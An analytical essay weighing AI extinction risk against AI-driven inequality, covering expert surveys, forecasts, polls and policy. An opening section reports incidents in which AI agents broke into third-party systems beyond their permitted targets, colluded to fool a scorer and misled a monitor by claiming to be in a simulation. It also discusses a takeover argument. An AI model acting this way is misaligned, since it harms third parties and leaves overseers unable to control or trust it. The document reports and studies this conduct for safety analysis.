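| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic had described three of these cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it regarded them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Its researchers later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the setting was real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames two forms of misalignment: the models read evidence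 in ways that justified continuing, and they pursued the task recklessly.

Anthropic concedes that it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The Hugging Face case calls for the same caution, because much of the evidence about the agents' motive also comes from what they wrote. The agents' actions do fit the motive METR describes, since they spent most of their work before the attack on ways to fool the scorer.

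The four cases contain no sign that the models coordinated with other agents, hid their actions or had goals beyond the exercise. Anthropic also searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, but about 98% of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models had little opportunity to attack anyone. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going beyond the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those rates may overstate or understate real-world behaviour, because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

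METR has documented dozens more similar incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### How far the incidents support the takeover argument

The incidents are strong evidence for the first step in the takeover argument, which is that AI systems can make and carry out long plans without human direction. They are also good evidence that training can leave an agent with the wrong priorities, because the agents continued their tasks when they should have stopped.

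The evidence for a drive for resources is weaker. The agents did collect accounts, credentials and computing power, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, but they used them for a test. The research model also stopped, which counts against the idea that such systems always continue. However, Anthropic found that it usually continued when researchers reran the episode, so the good outcome may have been lucky. No agent in these cases fought people for control of anything large, and the incidents provide no estimate of who would win if one did.

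The Hugging Face attack bears on a weak point in Karnofsky's scenario, the assumption that AI systems around the world would act together against humans. Hundreds of agents did cooperate without being instructed to, and some made sacrifices for the group. But they had an unusually strong common interest, since a general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. They still came into conflict at times over shared equipment, and they had not found a general method by the end of the period METR studied. Cooperation against humanity would have to continue despite much larger differences of interest, including those among systems from rival companies.

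The attack also adds to the doubt about Thorstad's test of GPT-4o, in which the model refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up cancer research. The agents in July could also tell that the attack was wrong, but they joined it. Their offence was far less serious than mass murder, so his example may still show a real limit on what AI models will do.

All these agents had been told to hack as part of an exercise, with their usual safeguards relaxed or absent. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and it calculates that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. This is a reason to expect fewer break-ins from commercial products, but it is less reassuring about the most capable systems, which companies must test without safeguards to find out what they can do.

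People also stopped the Hugging Face attack within days, partly by using AI. But the agents had been trying to deceive a scorer and made little effort to hide from human security staff, so stopping them is weak evidence that people would catch agents that tried to hide.

### Why survival so far proves little

Modern humans have survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease for roughly 3,000 centuries. If these natural dangers had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would be less than one in a trillion, so the natural risk is almost certainly far lower.

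The takeover argument concerns AI systems that could defeat humans. Nobody has yet built one, so they have no track record. The years in which weaker systems have not ended civilisation provide little evidence about how dangerous these systems would be.

Even if the past ten years were a fair test, they would provide little evidence about the risk of extinction from AI. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that this risk is zero or 1% a year. At 1% a year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten years, so after ten safe years this person should still put the probability of the 1% risk at about 47%. Also, anyone alive to look back would see that humanity had survived, however great the danger had been.

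Smaller failures are more informative, as a cracked engine part can warn of a crash, but only if the same fault could also cause the larger disaster. Recklessness in pursuing a task could plausibly be such a fault, because the argument that AI could take over does not require it to be hostile. But stealing a credential is so far from controlling the world that a count of incidents cannot be converted directly into a probability of extinction.

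### Why the economic harm is easier to argue from

Economists who warn about AI's effect on jobs can cite data that are updated every month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have published indicators so that others can follow the hiring gap, and governments collect separate data to check it against. The research is still young, as the title of Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* suggests, but critics can at least test rival explanations with the same data.

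Evidence about AI agents is patchier. Most of it is in the private records of the companies that built them, and the companies do not always know what those records contain. Anthropic did not discover the January 2026 break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 until August, because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. One of its monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled the monitor.

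This difference gives economic harm an advantage in public debate that has little to do with how large the harm is. A politician can quote a 19% gap and name the people it affects, but the probability of extinction is disputed and there are no victims to name.

Forecasts of permanent inequality lack this advantage. Better records would help with both harms. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious to independent investigation, which would make misbehaviour easier to track from year to year. Labour economists could similarly track inequality by following profits and ownership as closely as they now follow hiring.

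## How experts rank the two harms

Payroll records and incident reports show the effects of today's AI, but the worst forms of both harms depend on much more capable systems. Estimates of how likely those harms are therefore rely largely on expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI over the next five years.

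The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 11% for inequality and unemployment and 9% for misaligned AI, assuming that governments and companies take sensible precautions. A "catastrophe" in this study could be anything from a $100 billion loss to human extinction, so the higher figure does not show that inequality is the greater danger.

### How the panel rated each risk

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

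For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. Someone might put 30 points on "substantial", 50 on "severe" and 20 on "catastrophic", which would mean a 20% chance of catastrophe. The researchers gave examples of each level for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
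| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for the four risks closest to the two harms.

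| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Experts who claimed expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Inequality and unemployment | Between 11% and 19% | 11% | 66 |

The range in the last row comes from the size of the drops. Misalignment fell by 8 points, one of the largest drops in the study, while inequality and unemployment fell by less.

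Neither harm corresponds to a single row. "Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception and hacking, whether the resulting harm comes from criminals, misaligned AI or an accident. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair division of AI's benefits, so it overlaps with inequality. For this reason, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding the probabilities. Under business as usual, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5% if every category described the same event, but it could also be far higher.

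### Why precautions do less about inequality

Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the highest estimates fell most. Precautions may be more effective against those risks, work on them may already be under way, or a high estimate may have more room to fall. The data do not show which of these explanations are correct.

The experts' written comments suggest that many saw inequality as a problem with causes outside AI. One expert described it as "deeply entrenched" in economic and social systems, and expected automation to destroy some jobs while enriching the owners of AI. Another called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* likewise suggests that safeguards on AI models may do little about market concentration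 or the replacement of human labour, and that these problems may call for competition policy and labour protections.

Opinions on misalignment were more divided. One expert expected that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, enough for a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. This expert thought that better security at AI companies and methods for detecting scheming might prevent the worst outcomes, but that much of the benefit would come from slowing AI progress. Some experts doubted that precautions would achieve much, since nobody has a good theory of how AI systems acquire goals. Others denied that AI has goals of its own.

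The experts may also have had different precautions in mind. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described pragmatic mitigations only briefly, and one expert on power centralisation assumed that such measures "target safety, not competition". An expert who assumed this would probably leave out taxes and transfers. The 11% may therefore reflect what experts expect governments to try, and a government willing to redistribute more could perhaps do much better.

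### One category for $100 billion and extinction

At $10 million per life, a million deaths are worth $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion loss that also counts as catastrophic. The deaths of all 8.2 billion people would be worth about $82,000 trillion, or 820,000 times the financial threshold. An expert who puts 10 points on "catastrophic" could mean a harm of any of these sizes.

Economic harm can reach the financial threshold without coming close to ending civilisation. One expert who rated inequality pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the lost pay would total $100 billion. This would count as catastrophic even if society were flourishing overall.

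A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that an inequality catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a hundred times the threshold. Suppose also that only one in 1,000 misalignment catastrophes would be extinction, and ignore all the others. With the panel's figures for pragmatic mitigations, the expected losses are:

- **Inequality and unemployment:** 11% × $10 trillion = $1.1 trillion.
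- **Misalignment:** 9% × 1/1,000 × $82,000 trillion = $7.4 trillion.

Misalignment comes out almost seven times worse, even though it is less likely to cause a catastrophe. The two harms would be equal if about one in 6,700 misalignment catastrophes caused extinction. The panel did not estimate that share, and someone who thinks extinction by 2030 is practically impossible could put it below that.

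The study doesn't support the opposite ranking either. When rating inequality, some experts may have been thinking of permanent authoritarian rule, which also counts as catastrophic and could destroy most of humanity's potential. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

They also rank the risks by average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), which makes the risk of extinction even harder to see. A risk with an 80% chance of substantial harm and a 20% chance of extinction scores 3.4, lower than the 3.5 for a risk with equal chances of substantial and severe harm and no chance of catastrophe. The study's five highest averages all lie between 3.44 and 3.49, so small differences decide their order.

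### Who gave the ratings

The researchers recruited people through invitations, referrals and a public sign-up form. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 completed the survey. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and people who choose to study a danger may be unusually concerned about it. About 79% of the experts lived in Europe or North America, so the panel had few members from the poorer countries that could lose most from inequality between nations.

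Largely different groups of experts rated misalignment and inequality. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation, which 80 experts were qualified to rate, runs from 12% to 25% under business as usual. With that much uncertainty, the two-point difference between 9% and 11% could easily be due to chance.

Averages can also hide disagreement. If nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 3% and a tenth puts it at 63%, the average is 9%, three times the estimate that most of the group gave. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts differed most about the chance of catastrophe, and that misalignment and power centralisation were among the risks with more disagreement.

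One question avoids the problem of different raters because every expert could choose up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns for the next five years. AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27% of experts. Power centralisation came second with 24%, and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with 22%. Neither misalignment nor inequality and unemployment made the top five. Most experts did not choose even the top-ranked risk, so there was no consensus about what deserves most attention.

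The panel did not assess which precautions would work or what they would cost, so its ratings could give a spending model a starting probability but not the effect of an extra dollar. The ratings are also a year old and predate the break-ins of July 2026, which might have changed the experts' views on misalignment.

### Estimates of extinction itself

Forecasters have given separate estimates for extinction, mostly over a longer period. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The first two rows below show the median answers for all causes together, as given in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The other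 rows show the medians for catastrophes caused by AI.

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |

The experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was over 30 times as likely as one by 2030. A five-year horizon therefore leaves out most of the danger they expected. It is also too short to show whether inequality has become permanent.

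The Delphi panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, is about 60 times the tournament experts' estimate of 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study defined a catastrophe, since the tournament required at least 800 million deaths and the Delphi study required only a million deaths or a large financial loss. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants had seen much less capable AI than the Delphi panel had.

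It is hard to know which group to trust. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, so their record may be weak evidence of their skill at forecasting a century ahead. The experts know the technology better, but specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

The comparison with inequality depends on whose forecast is used. The tournament's experts put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%. On the scale built from Jones's utility function, a permanent moderate income gap is as bad as a 4.3% risk of immediate extinction, so about a 70% chance of the gap would be as bad as a 3% extinction risk. The superforecasters put extinction from all causes at 1%, and a 23% chance of the gap would match even that total. Both the 70% and 23% figures are rough, since extinction late in the century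 would be less bad than extinction now.

Both worries are also common among AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of causing an outcome as bad as human extinction. More than half thought that inequality worsened by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. The survey doesn't rank the two harms, because respondents gave a probability for extinction but a level of concern for inequality.

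### Panels that cover both subjects

The best expert forecasts of inequality come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. In one of its scenarios, AI progresses rapidly and surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

Even in that scenario, the economists forecast only a moderate rise in inequality. They expect the richest tenth of US households to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050. Wealth would then be about as concentrated as it was before the Second World War, and slightly more concentrated than it is worldwide today. They expect annual economic growth of 3.5%, and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 62% to 55%. They attribute about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

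These forecasts are far milder than the scenarios in which wages collapse and owners no longer need anyone else. Unless the economists are badly wrong, highly capable AI would not by itself produce extreme inequality within 25 years. But they consider a much wider range of outcomes plausible in the rapid scenario, and an unequal social order could become permanent after 2050.

About 72% of the economists support retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 37% support a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. Retraining helps people who can find other work, so it would do little to reduce inequality if AI could do nearly everything more cheaply than people.

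*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a project that collects monthly forecasts of both economic and catastrophic outcomes from the same 339 experts. The median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the level when the experts answered.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later round, which covers the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity. This threshold is much clearer than the Delphi study's "catastrophic" level. The round also covers the chance that one of the ten largest economies slides into authoritarian rule, which bears on whether inequality could become permanent. For many of these questions, the panel gives separate answers for different speeds of AI progress, so researchers can see whether people who expect faster AI also expect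 more of both harms.

The panel can also show how opinions change. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panel members returned this year to a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. But a question's wording can still mislead. An update to the discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its account of an early question after criticism from readers. The question had asked people to predict a later judgement by others rather than to estimate the probability of an event.

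### Why the experts disagree

More forecasts will settle little unless researchers also know why people's forecasts differ so much. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 AI sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. The two groups disagreed strongly about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and long discussions barely narrowed the gap.

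In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of such disputes in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones. They then compared every optimistic argument about a topic with every pessimistic one, looking for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled the others.

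| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of what will happen | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Causes, or how one thing leads to another | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

The few remaining disagreements are about definitions. Koçak and colleagues argue that new evidence can change forecasts and research can narrow disputes about causes, but disputes about values require negotiation. By that reasoning, the employment debate should be the easier one to resolve, because nearly half of its root disagreements are about forecasts, and economists can check job forecasts against new data every month.

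Forecasts about extinction are harder to check. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain the failures of other systems. Steady progress without a disaster would be some evidence for LeCun on the first point. The second is harder to test because those failures may have no precedent, and if Yampolskiy is right, people may find out too late to respond.

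Only 37% of the optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about jobs were incompatible, compared with 82% for existential risk. Conclusions about jobs are more often compatible because a person can consistently believe that AI will make society richer and that many workers will lose out.

Disputes about inequality may be harder to resolve than disputes about employment. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also disagree about whether the transition is worth the damage to social stability, and whether it calls for urgent action even if people benefit on average. Employment data could not settle these last two questions because they are about values.

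Karger and colleagues concluded that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of disagreement about how fast AI would improve. Economists may therefore remain almost as divided after further leaps in AI capability, until they can observe the effects on wages and ownership.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the language models compared people who had never debated each other. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This supports the accuracy of the summaries more than the accuracy of the models' classification of disagreements.

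The study also compares optimists with pessimists on one topic at a time, so it never compares someone who fears extinction with someone who fears inequality. Those two people might accept the same forecasts but rank the harms differently, because one gives great weight to future generations and the other gives priority to people who are poor today. The figures of 11% and 7% may therefore greatly understate how much values affect the ranking.

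## Whether attention to extinction crowds out concern about inequality

Some critics think that merely talking about extinction draws attention, money and legislation away from people whom AI is already hurting. If they are right, campaigning to prevent extinction makes inequality worse, even if both problems deserve action.

### The distraction claim

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replied that the letter's hypothetical risks distract from what companies are doing now. Their examples include exploiting workers, taking data to build products that profit a handful of firms, and concentrating power in ways that make society more unequal. They also object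 to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" because it makes AI seem responsible for its builders' decisions.

An editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that doomsday talk benefits AI companies because the idea of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted by the philosopher Huw Price in *Big bang, low bar*, 2024). The editors also feared that this idea would push countries into an AI race and let a narrow group of executives dominate the debate.

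In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender write that some employers lay off people from stable jobs, then rehire them at lower pay to correct the output of the systems that replaced them. Bender repeated the charge of distraction to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering* (2026).

The claim is most plausible for institutions, because parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. Thorstad notes that Britain's prime minister convened an international summit on existential risk from AI in 2023, that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million in 2024 for work on it, and that California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, aimed largely at such risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a House of Lords committee's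 warning that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers. It also argues that rich countries' fear of extinction encourages investment in AI while poorer countries bear the costs.

These examples show that extinction has received attention but not that inequality has lost any. Whether it has depends on where the time and money would otherwise have gone. A $10 million gift to AI safety costs workers $10 million if the donor would otherwise have given it to a legal fund for workers, but nothing if it would have gone to an art museum.

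### Shared causes

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into four supposed effects: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering those debates towards the future, and politicians writing laws for future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take effort away from present harms.

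They find little support for the claim. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

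One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer, though readers can check most of the evidence. A bigger problem is that most of the examples concern deepfakes and bias, and politicians could act on both while still neglecting inequality. A vetoed bill also takes up legislators' time.

Others reply that the two harms share some causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI can make other existential risks worse, much as in Kasirzadeh's scenario of gradual collapse. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Even the critics partly agree with people who fear an AI takeover about the cause. Gebru and colleagues blame a race driven by profit, and Growiec and Prettner expect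 the same kind of competition to make firms hand over more and more decisions to AI.

Price thinks the *Nature* editorial overlooks a basic safety rule: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. The rule is a good reason not to dismiss extinction as speculative. But it does not determine how a government should divide its budget, and Price accepts that limited time and money force choices.

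### An experiment with news headlines

The main test of the distraction claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

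Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they occurred.

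The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average ratings.

| What participants rated | Earlier result | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, could be chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May), could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
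| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm but didn't consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The fall of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the June experiment. The June results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so they rule out a large drop among those participants. But the May and June results differ by more than chance would easily explain. The May experiment included Britons and had each person rate one harm of each kind instead of all of them, and either difference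 might have affected the results.

The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

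Reading five headlines is also very different from following the news for years. Participants could rate both harms highly without having to choose between them, whereas a minister who funds one programme may have to cut another. The immediate harms in the experiments included bias, misinformation and job losses, which differ from a wider gap between rich and poor. Someone could stay just as worried about losing their job but stop caring who owns the AI companies.

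### Budgets, laws and news coverage

The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly counts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for groups that work on AI ethics and search data showing that public interest in the subject has held steady or grown. This evidence makes a collapse in attention to present harms unlikely. But interest in AI as a whole has risen enormously, and concern about present harms might have grown faster if nobody had talked about extinction.

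News coverage gives no clear sign of displacement either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that socioeconomic or environmental risks, a category that includes inequality, were covered in 37.3% of the American articles it examined, 44.6% of the South African ones and 28.9% of the Indian ones. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that academics rather than politicians led the Swedish debate after ChatGPT appeared. This is some evidence against the idea that political leaders use doomsday talk to steer the news. A better test would compare how often newspapers covered inequality just before and after a burst of stories about extinction.

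### What Americans say they fear

Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report on a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many of the same respondents said so about protecting the country's workers. Fewer than half said so about competing with China, so people did not simply call everything important. But the poll did not make them choose between workers and human control, so it can't show which they would put first.

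Small changes in wording produce quite different results, especially on jobs:

- **Jobs in general:** Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) asked whether AI would lead to fewer jobs, more jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. In June, 71% said fewer, up from 64% in 2024.
- **One's own household:** Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% fear AI could put them or someone in their household out of work.
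- **Human survival:** 73% are concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

These figures don't establish that Americans fear extinction more than unemployment, or even about equally, because people can be concerned about something they don't expect to happen, such as extinction with a 2% chance. The Pew question, by contrast, was about what people expect. When Hoes and Gilardi asked about likelihood, respondents rated existential harm well below immediate harm. The answers offered also affect the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found that 37% of people in a Pew survey chose a middle answer when they could, although negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys he compared.

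Fear for jobs has grown while warnings about extinction have become more common. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). This suggests that warnings about extinction do not strongly distract the public from job losses, though news of layoffs could have outweighed a weak effect.

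None of these questions mentions the gap between rich and poor. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* comes closer because it let people answer in their own words. Roughly one in five of those who answered mentioned job loss, automation or wealth concentrating among AI's owners, but the figure combines all three.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested inequality as a separate theme. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a list of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. They wanted to find which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

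Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs were the most persuasive and messages about existential risk the least. Inequality was also among the weaker themes, though it did best with people aged 25 to 34. So the public's worry about jobs does not amount to support for action on inequality. Because extinction messages were even less persuasive, they are unlikely to explain the weak response to inequality. The results may depend on the particular messages, since each theme had only three. The researchers are also campaigners looking for an effective way to build pressure for AI regulation, and the persuasiveness of a message does not show how large a harm is.

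### Using unrest over jobs to stop AI

Fear for jobs might help to prevent extinction if it moves people more than fear of extinction does. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger over automation to win an international ban on advanced AI research.

Sterri and Skjelbred are responding to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggested allowing AI accidents to happen and using the resulting alarm to win a ban. They doubt this would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, a very large one might come too late, and the most dangerous systems might behave well until nobody could stop them. Mass job losses would be harder to explain away. Unions already have members and contacts in many countries, and small businesses that feared ruin might join them.

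The plan depends on workers losing their jobs quickly. If automation is slow, people find other work or blame themselves for not learning new skills, and governments can calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred write that workers "need to feel the pain", and therefore suggest that people who fear extinction might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections, taxes on the use of AI and a universal basic income.

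This would mean letting people suffer for the sake of a ban that might never come. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that the strategy is "ethically dubious", but they consider it better than allowing accidents, because society generally lets firms replace workers with machines. The usual justification for replacing workers, that automation makes almost everyone richer in the long run, applies poorly here because the plan is to stop the technology before workers receive most of those benefits. Opposing income support for laid-off workers is also different from letting firms replace them.

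The strategy could even increase the risk of extinction. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that unemployed experts might be more willing to misuse AI, that unrest could bring authoritarian governments to power, and that international tension could make nuclear war more likely. A labour movement might also want to ban AI safety research. Dangerous AI might arrive before mass unemployment, though they think this is less likely because investors need to see profitable products before they fund the next generation of AI.

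Unions would also be unlikely to trust or follow people who had helped destroy their members' jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some activists could speed up automation while others built the coalition. Unions would have to remain unaware of this arrangement, and its publication in a journal makes that harder.

So far, automation has not produced the sudden shock that the plan requires. In American payroll data, firms have mostly hired fewer young people while total employment has grown. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people rarely connect the risk to their own jobs with politics and often think it is up to them to retrain. If the ban never came, workers would have gone without protection just as they were losing the power to strike, which might make inequality permanent.

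Trippenbach and colleagues prefer to campaign on jobs and children without making anything worse. This avoids the main ethical problem, but the resulting laws might not reduce the risk of extinction. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that a ban on using AI would leave companies free to keep developing it. Once the ban ended, the companies could release much more powerful systems all at once.

### Policies for one harm or both

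A tax on the use of AI could reduce both harms. It would slow automation, give researchers more time to make AI safe, and raise money for people who lose their jobs. It would affect the risk of takeover only if it also covered the AI that companies use internally to build more advanced systems.

The best tax rate on AI services depends on the government's aim. Suppose companies sell $500 billion of AI services a year. A 10% tax that left sales unchanged would raise $50 billion. If a 50% tax cut sales to $80 billion, it would raise $40 billion and slow AI far more. A government that mainly wanted to support displaced workers would choose the lower rate, while one that mainly feared extinction might choose the higher.

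Other policies compete only for staff and money. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data. A company that wants to prevent discrimination might make this a priority, while one that fears an AI takeover might expect it to achieve little and assign its engineers elsewhere.

Under Carvalho's proposal for national AI systems outside the United States, more countries would share in the profits from advanced AI, and no single country's companies could cut off the rest. But there would also be more developers to monitor, and more of them racing to catch up. Letting only a few licensed companies train the most powerful systems would make inspection easier, but it would protect those companies from competition and leave their owners with a larger share of the gains.
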